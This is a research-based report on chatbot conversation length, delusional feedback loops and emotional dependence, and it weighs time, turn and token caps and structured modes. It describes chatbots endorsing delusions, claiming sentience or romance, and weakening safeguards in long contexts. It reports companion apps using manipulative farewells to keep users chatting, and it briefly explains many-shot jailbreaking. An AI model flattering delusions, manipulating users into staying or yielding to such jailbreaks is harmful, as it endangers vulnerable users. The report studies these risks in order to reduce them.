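Escalation happens within a single conversation, while emotional dependence builds over weeks, and either can occur without the other. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a month and would not miss it can still spend a night reading replies that affirm their belief that they have overturned physics. The distinction matters most for session caps, which make sense as protection against escalation only if conversations become more dangerous as they get longer.

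### OpenAI's account of its own safeguards

In the best-known acknowledgement of the problem, *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI did not say how many messages this took or how often it happened. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, so break reminders had not removed the weakness.

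OpenAI has since reported two rounds of improvement. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because failure was likely. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training that helps the model interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm scenarios and by 16% in scenarios where the user might harm someone else. The announcement gives no starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another.

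These results come from OpenAI's own tests. The May work covers acute danger to the user or others. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for long conversations in which a chatbot gradually comes to endorse a false belief.

### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for that slower process. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot, whose training rewarded replies that people liked, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user takes this for an independent opinion, grows more certain and writes a more definite version of the suspicion. That version is now in the context window, so the next reply starts from it.

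The chatbot's part in the loop depends on in-context learning, a language model's tendency to follow patterns in the text it is processing. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that attackers exploit this tendency deliberately. In many-shot jailbreaking, they fill the context with examples of a forbidden behaviour, and more examples make the model more likely to continue the pattern. A long transcript of agreeable replies may have a similar effect when a user is in a delusional episode, even though the user isn't attempting an attack.

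The person's half of the loop depends on how people weigh evidence. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, and that isolated people have fewer friends or relatives who might contradict the chatbot. They simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, whose level of paranoia varied, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but transcripts of real conversations are better evidence about people.

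### Measuring who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model of the loop to 390,447 messages in the chats of 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. Most of those whose chatbot the researchers could identify had mainly used GPT-4o. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. A message counted if it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and was not a joke or a story. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

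The model allows four paths of influence:

- **Chatbot to person.** A delusional reply makes the user's next messages more likely to be delusional.
- **Person to chatbot.** The chatbot mirrors what the user has just written.
- **Person to self.** Users continue in the direction of their own earlier messages.
- **Chatbot to itself.** The chatbot stays consistent with its own earlier replies.

It measures influence in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are convenient because separate influences can be added together. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting odds.

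Influence also fades. Every time the affected speaker takes a turn, the model updates each path by the same rule:

influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence at the previous turn + new delusional messages)

The decay rate, λ, determines how quickly old messages lose influence. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ λ, is the number of turns it takes for half the influence to disappear. The model multiplies the influence by a coefficient for that path and adds the result to the speaker's baseline log-odds.

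The table shows the estimates, with the last two columns in log-odds. The third column of figures can be calculated from the first two, because influence decays once before it reaches the next turn.

| Path | Coefficient | Half-life, in the affected speaker's turns | Effect of one delusional message on the next turn | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
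| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the user's influence on the chatbot, because more than three-quarters of that influence has gone by the time the chatbot replies. The rest is still the largest immediate effect in the table, but it almost disappears within three replies. The chatbot's influence on itself starts lower and lasts much longer. It averaged 1.09 log-odds units over all chatbot messages, enough to triple the odds of another delusional reply. In about a quarter of those messages it exceeded 2 units, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. Users' influence on themselves was that strong in only 2.8% of their messages.

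Influence with a half-life of two and a half replies can still matter in a conversation of hundreds, because new messages add to it before it has gone. For a chatbot with average parameters and a user who writes nothing delusional, the published baseline chance of the chatbot endorsing a delusion in any one reply is 7%. After one delusional reply, the chance for the next reply rises to 17%. It is 29% after two in a row, 42% after three and 60% after five, and it would level off at about 81% in an unbroken run. If only every fifth reply were delusional, most of the influence would fade between them, and the chance would never rise above 22%.

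On these estimates, a conversation can become delusional within a handful of replies, which may take only a few minutes. California's one-hour session cap would come too late to prevent that, although it could limit how long the conversation stays delusional.

### How far to trust the estimates

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without the path from chatbot to person, as if chatbots only echoed their users. This version fitted the data much worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three fewer parameters. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help to predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, which is weaker than ordinary causation. Someone entering a manic episode may write in an increasingly delusional way whatever the chatbot does. If the chatbot quickly repeats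 the same themes, its replies will seem to cause messages that the person would have written anyway. Only an experiment could rule this out, and deliberately encouraging people's delusions would be unethical.

The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself has a similar weakness. A user message like "go on" is labeled negative because it doesn't endorse a delusion, but it still asks for more of the same. The model has no variable for the topic, so some of the consistency it attributes to the chatbot may come from the user's request.

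The labels are also imperfect, though the statistical model treats them all as correct. Most of the three human raters disagreed with the labeller on a quarter of the chatbot messages it marked as delusional, and on a third of the user messages it marked that way. Random errors would usually make influence look weaker than it is. But the labeller read each message together with the three before it, so one delusional message could affect the label on the next and make influence appear to last longer than it does.

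The 19 people sent in their transcripts because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, so the estimates describe conversations that went badly. Such conversations are probably a small minority. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but warned that such rare events are hard to count.

The model sets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. This assumption matters particularly for format limits, because it means the model cannot be used to test whether starting a new conversation breaks the loop. In at least one of these cases it probably didn't, because the user kept pasting the same text into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality.

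### Experiments on the chatbot

Researchers can test the chatbot's half of the loop without putting anyone at risk. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the real conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They gave these to newer models and had another model score the replies. They then retested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation added before each stretch. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the original stretch alone and 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

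A longer history contains more text and more bad examples. To separate the two effects, the researchers held constant the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behaviour being measured. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of replies that expressed affection or claimed a relationship by about 6 percentage points, and the rate of delusional replies by about 4. It also lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4 points. Extra length had no clear effect on flattery or on active help with self-harm or violence.

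GPT-5.4 never helped with self-harm in the short-history test, but it became less likely to speak up against it as the conversation lengthened. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions would not detect that omission, which may explain why OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations while this test found frequent failures. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because the judge scored every reply in a selected stretch, including some that may not have needed to repeat an earlier warning.

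The experiment is the most direct evidence that length can weaken a chatbot's safeguards, but it added only earlier messages from the same troubled conversations, so it does not show that a long harmless conversation has the same effect. The added messages also came mostly from older models, and GPT-5.4 might never have written those replies itself. The 350-message condition could include only stretches that already had that many messages before them, so part of the increase may reflect differences between those conversations and the rest.

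The choice of model made a larger difference than the length of the history. With the short history, GPT-4o failed to discourage self-harm in 70% of replies, 40 percentage points more than GPT-5.4. Adding 350 messages to the history raised GPT-5.4's failure rate by 11 points. Newer models were not always safer. On the stretches of conversation chosen to test whether a model endorses delusions, GPT-5.4 endorsed them in 1.2% of replies and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 62.3%.

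### When a longer history makes a chatbot safer

Nicholls and colleagues found that the same conversation history could make some models' replies riskier and others' safer. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, a researcher played Lee, a fictional user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name, claimed to be conscious and begun keeping a log of "evidence" with Lee. The team then sent test messages, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication, to five models that had been given none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

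GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so its risk did not depend on a long conversation. The safety scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant rose as the history grew. These two models seem to have used the earlier messages as evidence that something was wrong, and they often drew on the established relationship to make a correction easier to accept. For these models, clearing the conversation would also remove the warning signs.

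The study used one invented conversation and, apart from a few spot checks, collected one reply for each combination of model, history and test message. The conversation also became more extreme as it got longer. Even so, the opposite results from identical text count against any general rule that chatbots become less safe as conversations get longer.

It is harder to explain why GPT-5.2 improved with a longer history while GPT-5.4 got worse in *DelusionEval*. One likely reason is that Nicholls and colleagues wrote their test messages to raise obvious clinical concerns, while real users often continue a delusion in short, affectionate or ambiguous messages that give the model less to react to. The real histories were also longer, at up to 400 extra messages.

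A chatbot can also recognise danger early and still respond badly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested how several models responded as mild odd experiences progressed to psychotic ideas. It found that Claude Haiku 4.5 quickly treated the early experiences as clinical, then recommended disengaging before it had much chance to explain what might be happening or help the user test the belief. An early cap could likewise end a conversation just as the chatbot begins to question the belief.

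### Equal length, opposite directions

If length alone caused escalation, conversations of equal length should escalate about equally. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues tested something close to this in *AI Psychosis* (2026) with simulated users, which developers also use in safety benchmarks. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and matched them with people who did not post about mental health. A language model imitated each person, based on five of their posts, in a 34-turn conversation with a chatbot. A classifier scored the simulated user's language from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts from the forums about paranoia and similar experiences.

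With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the first group and fell by 0.013 for the comparison group. Llama and Qwen, two open models, gave nearly the same results. The direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. A straight line with the published average and slope would pass the maximum score of 1 before the conversation ended, so the rise must have slowed.

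The researchers then tried adding the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's prompt before each reply. The first group's score now fell by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5, and the other two models showed a similar reversal. This safety control acts on content, and it worked without shortening the conversation.

The test favoured the intervention because the chatbot received the same score that the researchers used to judge the result. The classifier had learned to recognise forums, so a chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject without weakening the user's belief. The researchers also did not run the simulated users without a chatbot's influence, so some of the original rise in the score may have come from a language model increasingly imitating its five sample posts. The study supports giving a chatbot better information about a user's state, but it cannot show how that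 would affect real people.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) better isolates the effect of content by comparing conversations in which a user's distress grew at the same pace, with and without a delusional explanation for it. A turn counter would not distinguish between the two kinds of conversation. In the more severe phases, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, made a safety intervention in 37.2% of replies to ordinary distress but only 8.3% when the user was also delusional. Other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, intervened more when the user was delusional.

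### Is length a cause or a marker?

Longer conversations could be associated with harm for several reasons. A long conversation history may weaken the chatbot's safeguards. People who are already unwell or isolated may talk for longer, as Dohnány and colleagues suggest. Or the harmful content may keep the conversation going, in which case length is a result of escalation.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the last possibility. The researchers labelled 391,562 messages in 19 people's chat logs for 28 behaviours and tested which behaviours predicted how much of the conversation remained, controlling for how far through the conversation the message appeared. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages in which the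 chatbot claimed to be sentient also preceded longer conversations.

The two behaviours often occurred together. Within three messages of a user's expression of romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. Romantic replies may hold a user's attention, or a user who already wants a long romantic conversation may prompt them. Limits on the chatbot's persona would directly restrict such replies, while a cap on conversation length would only shorten the conversation that followed.

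Conversation length is a poor indicator of danger in the same logs. The 19 people had 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages and an average of about 82, so a small number of very long conversations held much of the text. A low turn cap would have interrupted those but missed anything harmful in the shorter ones.

This study draws on almost the same transcripts as *DelusionEval* and the model by Mehta and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. All three depend on the experiences of about 19 people, most of whom talked to models that companies have since replaced.

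There is good experimental evidence that a longer troubled history can cause some models to give worse replies, but there is no such evidence for effects on users' beliefs. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the condition. A trial could help without encouraging anyone's delusions by randomly assigning ordinary users different limits on session length and comparing how their conversations develop.

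The value of a cap on conversation length depends on why long conversations become harmful. If the accumulated text weakens the chatbot, a cap has to clear the context as well as interrupt the user. If unwell people talk for longer, ending the conversation leaves them as unwell as before, though it may give them time to sleep or speak to someone else. If the chatbot's romantic replies or claims of sentience prolong the conversation, the operator would do better to prevent those replies than to rely on a cap.

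## Setting time limits, turn limits and break reminders

An operator that limits how much people talk to a chatbot has to decide what to count, over what period, how firmly to enforce the limit and what happens when a user reaches it. The right choices depend on which harm the limit is meant to reduce. A session cap interrupts a conversation that may be escalating. A daily cap reduces total exposure, which matters more when the concern is emotional dependence or less time for sleep, school and other people.

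### Minutes, turns or tokens

Time limits work best in minutes when the concern is lost time, because an hour of chat takes an hour from sleep whether the user sends ten messages or a hundred. Parents also understand minutes. But operators must decide which minutes count. Someone who reads a reply, makes tea and comes back may have used the chatbot for three minutes out of twenty. An operator can pause the timer after, say, two minutes without a message, but slow readers then get extra time, and voice mode needs its own rule because people often listen in silence.

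Turn limits track escalation better than time limits, because in Mehta and colleagues' model influence fades with each turn, and a fast typist can get through as many turns in ten minutes as someone else does in an hour. But a turn cap low enough to stop a delusion from taking hold would be close to Microsoft's first limit for Bing, and would cut short most homework sessions. A cap of 50 or 100 turns would take effect too late to stop the delusion.

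Tokens are the fragments of words in which a language model processes text. A token count measures how much text the model has to process, so a token limit suits the narrower problem that *DelusionEval* found, where a long troubled history made a model's replies less safe. Users can't see tokens or plan around them, so a token limit works better as a trigger for resetting the context than as a reason to send the user away. An operator can use both units, limiting the user's time in minutes and the model's history in tokens.

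### The session, the day or the night

A session cap needs a rule for when a new session begins. If the cap is one hour and a five-minute pause starts a new session, a determined user can still chat for 280 minutes of a five-hour evening. If the pause has to last an hour, the maximum falls to 180 minutes. The length of the break matters as much as the length of the session, so an operator should set both.

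Session length may also be a poor guide to dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults' usage habits with how dependent they felt on AI chatbots. Frequent use and changes in use over time seemed to indicate dependence better than session length did, and participants who felt dependent reported using chatbots several times a day. These findings are correlations based on self-reports, but they suggest that most caps miss frequent, short use. A user who opens an app twenty times a day for three minutes each time spends an hour on it in total, and never reaches a one-hour session cap or a two-hour daily cap.

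*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that the main risk is a gradual change in where people look for support, so rules should address behaviour over time instead of the individual session. An operator could do some of this without reading any messages. It could count how often each user returns and, if the number rises from month to month, switch off notifications or suggest a break.

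A night limit is meant to protect sleep, and South Korea tried one nationally. From November 2011 until 2021, it barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used survey answers from about 244,000 adolescents between 2011 and 2015 to compare changes among those aged 15 or below with changes among older teenagers, whom the ban did not cover. In 2012, daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more in the younger group. By 2014 the difference was 1.1 minutes and no longer distinguishable from chance, and the 2015 estimate was a small increase. The study found no effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

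Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, analysed the 2011 and 2012 rounds of the same survey and did find a 1.5-minute gain in sleep. They also estimated that the ban reduced the probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points. The two analyses differ on whether the ban had any benefit, but in both, any benefit was tiny.

An average can hide a larger effect on a few people. If only one teenager in twenty had been playing after midnight, an average fall of 3.6 minutes across the whole group would mean 73 minutes for each of those players. Even so, their extra sleep raised the group's average by no more than a minute or two. The ban blocked online games but left the rest of the internet open, as would a night limit on a single chatbot. An operator that wants users to sleep should measure their sleep, or at least their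 activity elsewhere on the phone, rather than assume they sleep once the app is closed.

### Stopping, slowing or only reminding

The mildest form of enforcement is a notice. In August 2025 OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that appears after a long chat. It has a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users can continue, but they have to click or tap through the notice first, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*.

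Alex Ambrose of ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, expects compulsory notices to end up like cookie banners, which most people dismiss without reading. Experience with other kinds of warning makes this a reasonable prediction, but Ambrose cites no test of break reminders in chatbots. None of the chatbot trials described so far randomly assigned a reminder, a session cap or a daily cap.

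An operator can easily test whether its break reminder works because it already logs which button the user presses and when the next message arrives. It can withhold the reminder from a random tenth of the users who would otherwise have seen it and compare how long the two groups continue. The comparison matters because some users were about to stop anyway.

Slowing the chatbot's replies is a middle option between reminding users to take a break and ending the conversation. The software might wait twenty seconds before each reply after the first hour, which would weaken the instant availability that teenagers describe as part of the attraction. Delays are less suited to preventing escalation. If influence passes from message to message, as Mehta and colleagues' model assumes, a delay spreads the same messages over more time without changing how each one influences the next. The operator should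 also tell users why replies have slowed, or they will mistake the delay for a fault and reload the page.

Of these options, only a hard stop works on users who do not want to leave, so it is also the only one they have a strong reason to get around. Ambrose points out that children can create extra accounts or borrow a parent's or friend's. China's experience with online games shows how often this happens and what else people do with the time.

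### What China's gaming limits achieved

In November 2019, China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. From September 2021, it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Players had to register with official identity documents, and the games logged them out when their time ended, a level of enforcement few chatbot operators could match.

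The largest study found no fall in heavy play. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed seven billion hours of play in games that use software from Unity, whose tools are common among small developers. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of player profiles that met this definition in an average week rose from 0.77% in the eleven weeks before the 2019 limit to 0.88% in the eleven weeks after it. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week, and a check on the stricter 2021 limit found a similar rise.

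The increase does not suggest that the limit backfired, because heavy play rose by more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Sweden and several other countries that had no such rule. The difference was also far smaller than the doubling that Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

The data show that the limit failed to reduce heavy gaming overall in this part of the market, but they do not include players' ages, so it is less clear that the limit failed among children. Zendle and colleagues cite a report by Tencent, China's largest games company, that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of the heavy players in the Unity data, and the limit had stopped all of them, the rate would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%. That drop is smaller than the ordinary variation between weeks, so it could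 easily go undetected. Zendle and colleagues still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation.

*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing minors with adults. It used a national household survey from before and after the 2021 limit and focused on high-school students aged 16 to 19, some of whom were too old for the rule to apply. A working-paper version reports that minors' daily internet use fell by about 56 minutes relative to adults', roughly a fifth of the earlier average. The share who played any games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58%. Each round of the survey included fewer than a thousand people of this age, so the exact figures are uncertain, but this is the best evidence that a strict cap can reduce use by the people it covers.

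Wang found that the students' grades did not improve, their study time did not clearly increase, and there were tentative signs of worse mental well-being. Mock-exam results from 19,203 students in one city also showed no robust effect. A chatbot cap could likewise reduce minutes of use without reducing loneliness or dependence, so an operator has to measure those outcomes separately.

### Where the time goes

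Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, asked 430 young people who had played online for at least two hours a day what they did when the 2021 limit stopped them. They could choose several answers:

| What they did when they could not play | Share of 430 heavy gamers |
|---|---|
| Watched short videos | 59% |
| Watched anime or television series | 51% |
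| Went out with family or friends | 38% |
| Played sports | 36% |
| Slept | 32% |
| Played other games without limits | 23% |
| Used a family member's identity to keep playing | 14% |
| Rented someone else's account | 3% |

Those who broke the rule had previously played for an average of 265 minutes a day, compared with 211 for the whole group. If the same is true of chatbots, the people who most need a cap will be the most likely to evade it.

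The answers do not show how much time moved from gaming to other activities. Many of these teenagers probably watched short videos before 2021, and the survey had no earlier figure for comparison. Wang's working paper, *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, provides better evidence of displacement, using data on mobile apps. Use of gaming apps fell after the limit, while use of social media and e-book apps rose. The paper estimates that the rule cut a typical student's permitted gaming from about 74 minutes a day to 26. Other online activities probably did not fill all of that time, because total internet use fell by almost an hour.

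The reported rate of cheating is probably too low. *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time* (2024), a published commentary on the survey, objects that Zhou and colleagues left out the 2019 limit, which already applied. Anyone who played online for two hours a day before September 2021 already exceeded that limit, so the 85% who said they complied with the new rule had apparently not complied with the old one. Wang also cites surveys of parents and students that put the share of minors using a parent's account at about a third.

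In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, a reply to their critics, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) widened the analysis to 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. Reported gaming fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 93.6% of the children said they complied. But the three hours permitted each week average only 26 minutes a day, so either many of the children were playing offline, which the researchers acknowledge is possible, or some were not complying.

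Displacement could be greater or smaller for chatbots than for games. China's rule covered the whole online games industry, whereas under California's daily cap a child can move to a rival. But a user who is attached to one companion may not accept a substitute, and so has more reason to open a second account with the same operator and try to rebuild the character there, as some of the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study did. An operator can detect some second accounts from device or payment details, but it can't see time spent with a competitor.

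### Goodbyes and notifications

A limit has less effect if other features of the product draw the user back. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp audited how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies.

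Five companion apps responded to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes with an emotional appeal. These appeals included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims of being hurt, and offers of a secret or a photograph. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. A sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, made no such appeals in 200 goodbyes, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

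De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. After a neutral goodbye, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. Replies in which the chatbot claimed to need the user or refused to let them go also lengthened the conversation, but by less.

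An extra 82 seconds is small compared with a one-hour cap, but the result matters more for break reminders, which depend on the user leaving voluntarily. A person who accepts the reminder and types "I should go" may get a reply that keeps them in the conversation. Curiosity explained why people stayed when they were promised a secret, and anger contributed to the extra messages in every condition. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers coded 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

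Shorter sessions would not solve this. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the most effective appeal, the promise of a secret, worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Operators also cannot count on customers to punish the tactic. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, claims of need and refusals to let the user leave made them more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it, but the promised secret did neither.

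To keep the character from controlling how a chat ends, the software can show the reminder or limit outside the conversation, in plain words from the operator, and provide a button that closes the chat without another reply. This is better than relying only on a rule about farewells, which would require the system to recognise a farewell in the text. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% contained one.

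Notifications can also conflict with a time limit. An app that stops a child at 60 minutes and then sends a message from the character at breakfast is both limiting use and encouraging it. The CHATBOT Act, a bill summarised by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), would require family accounts for children under 13. Parents could use these accounts to set time and memory limits, turn off notifications and disable rewards for engagement, and the most protective settings would be the default. Ambrose objects that most platforms already offer such controls and that the law should leave them to parents. In either case, an operator that introduces a cap should turn off messages that invite the user back the same day and should not reward daily streaks.

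### What a 60-minute cap would remove

The effect of a daily cap depends on how use is spread across people. The figures below are invented but follow the usual pattern of many light users and a few very heavy ones. They describe 1,000 users on one day and assume that everyone chats as before until the cap stops them.

| Users | Minutes each without a cap | Total minutes | Minutes a 60-minute cap removes |
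|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 6 | 3,300 | 0 |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 120 | 45 | 5,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 180 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 320 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| **1,000** | **25 on average** | **25,000** | **6,500** |

The cap affects 80 people (8% of users) and removes 6,500 of the 25,000 minutes of chat time (26%). A two-hour cap would affect only 30 people and remove 3,200 minutes (12.8%).

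If half of the removed time moves to another account or product, the real reduction is 3,250 minutes, or 13%. If that time moves to a competitor, the operator will still record a 26% reduction and could report twice the real effect.

The effect of a limit also depends on whose time moves. If the ten heaviest users find a way to continue and everyone else accepts the limit, 2,600 minutes move and 3,900 disappear. Total use then falls by 15.6%, which looks better than 13%, but the ten people who were chatting for more than five hours a day are still doing so. An operator should therefore report the change among its heaviest users separately from the overall change.

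An operator cannot predict the effect of a session cap from these figures. A 60-minute cap would affect someone who chats for 90 minutes in one sitting, but not someone who spreads the 90 minutes over three 30-minute sittings. To estimate the effect, the operator needs the length of each sitting and the gaps between them.

### When the limit arrives

An expired limit is usually only an inconvenience, and a few simple measures can reduce it. The chatbot should finish the reply it has started, and the screen should state when chat will be available again. The user should still be able to read and copy the conversation, so that a pupil, for example, does not lose an evening's notes.

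The serious danger is that the timer runs out while someone is describing a plan to kill themselves, because a limit based only on format will close that conversation like any other. The person may feel rejected, perhaps late at night after telling nobody else. De Freitas and colleagues mention earlier research in which a small share of companion-app users disclosed mental health crises and the chatbots often responded inadequately or even harmfully, so keeping the conversation open is not automatically safer. The aim should be to get the person to better help without an abrupt break.

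A warning is the simplest remedy. Notices ten minutes and two minutes before the end give the user time to raise whatever matters most or to contact someone else. Every cap should have these notices, because they are easy to add and require no judgement about the messages. They cannot help a person whose crisis begins in the last minute or who has nobody to contact.

A handover connects the person with human help. At minimum, the closing screen should show a crisis line for the user's country, with a button that starts the call or text. A live transfer to a counsellor would be easier for someone in distress, but the operator must have trained people available at that hour who speak the user's language. For children, alerting a parent is sometimes the right option, but it can also expose a child to danger at home. Ambrose raises this problem about giving parents access to chat logs, since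 some parents do not act in their children's interests.

The remaining option is a short extension, which an operator can offer to anyone who presses a button marked "I need help now" or grant automatically when a classifier detects a crisis. Suppose 10,000 conversations reach the cap, 20 of them involve a crisis, and the classifier detects 18 of the 20 but also flags 2% of the rest. It will grant about 218 extensions, of which 200 are unnecessary. At ten minutes each, those 200 add 2,000 minutes, an average of 12 seconds per conversation. Because this adds so little time, the operator should set the classifier to err heavily towards extending. The classifier will still miss two people in crisis, so the button and the crisis line should stay on every closing screen.

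Some users will learn that mentioning suicide gets them ten more minutes. The operator can limit the damage by restricting the extra time to immediate safety and finding help, with no companion character. That restriction also protects users who really are in danger. The *DelusionEval* results suggest that the chatbot could be at its least reliable if they continued for ten more minutes in the same long context. A fresh context with a brief note of the warning signs would be safer, provided the user does not have to explain everything again.

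None of the chatbot studies described so far tested a cut-off during a crisis, so the case for these remedies rests on reasoning about how each could fail. Before launch, an operator should test them in simulated conversations where the user discloses a crisis one minute before the limit, at the limit and on the closing screen. Crisis-line workers should judge the results. After launch, the operator should review every case near the limit in which a user pressed the help button or the classifier detected a crisis, and ask users who are willing to say what happened after the chat closed.

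## Replacing open-ended chat with structured modes

A structured mode restricts what the user can enter, what the chatbot can write back, or both. Many products that look structured restrict only one of the two. These restrictions change the conversation from the first message, whereas a time limit leaves it unchanged until the time runs out.

### From free chat to fixed menus

| Mode | Who writes the words | Who chooses the next step | What can still go wrong |
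|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | The user and the model, both freely | Mostly the user | Anything the content filters miss, including slow escalation |
| Single-purpose assistant, such as a maths tutor | The user and the model, on one subject | The user, within that subject | Either of them drifts off the subject |
| Guided exercise with typed answers | Staff write the questions and the user types the answers | The program, following a script | The program misreads an answer and carries on |
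| Branching story generated live | The model | The user, from the options on screen | The model writes a harmful scene or option |
| Fixed menu | Staff, in advance | The user, from the options on screen | The option the user needs is missing, or an error reaches everyone who picks it |

A single-purpose assistant is usually a general language model with instructions in its system prompt to keep to one subject. Users can still type anything, so a pupil can start describing a breakup halfway through a fractions exercise, and the model has to handle the change of subject. Keeping a chatbot to its subject is therefore mostly content filtering, even though New York's law exempts some single-purpose products.

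In a guided exercise, the user answers a fixed series of questions, such as what happened, what they thought about it and what evidence supports that thought. Typed answers make the exercise personal, but a simple program may move on to the next question whatever the user writes, even if it is alarming.

A fixed menu is the easiest mode to check. A menu with four options at each of six steps has 5,461 possible screens, including the opening and final screens. An editor could read them all in about 91 hours at a minute each, and everyone who made the same choices would then see the same approved words.

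If a language model writes the screens live, nobody can read them all in advance, because two users who press the same buttons may get different text. If one screen in 10,000 is unacceptable and users open a million screens a day, about 100 unacceptable screens will appear every day. A menu of this kind still needs a content filter that checks the options as well as the story. The buttons prevent users from typing instructions designed to defeat the safeguards, but the model can still build on its own earlier text. In Mehta and colleagues' model of delusional conversations, a chatbot's own earlier text had the most lasting influence on it.

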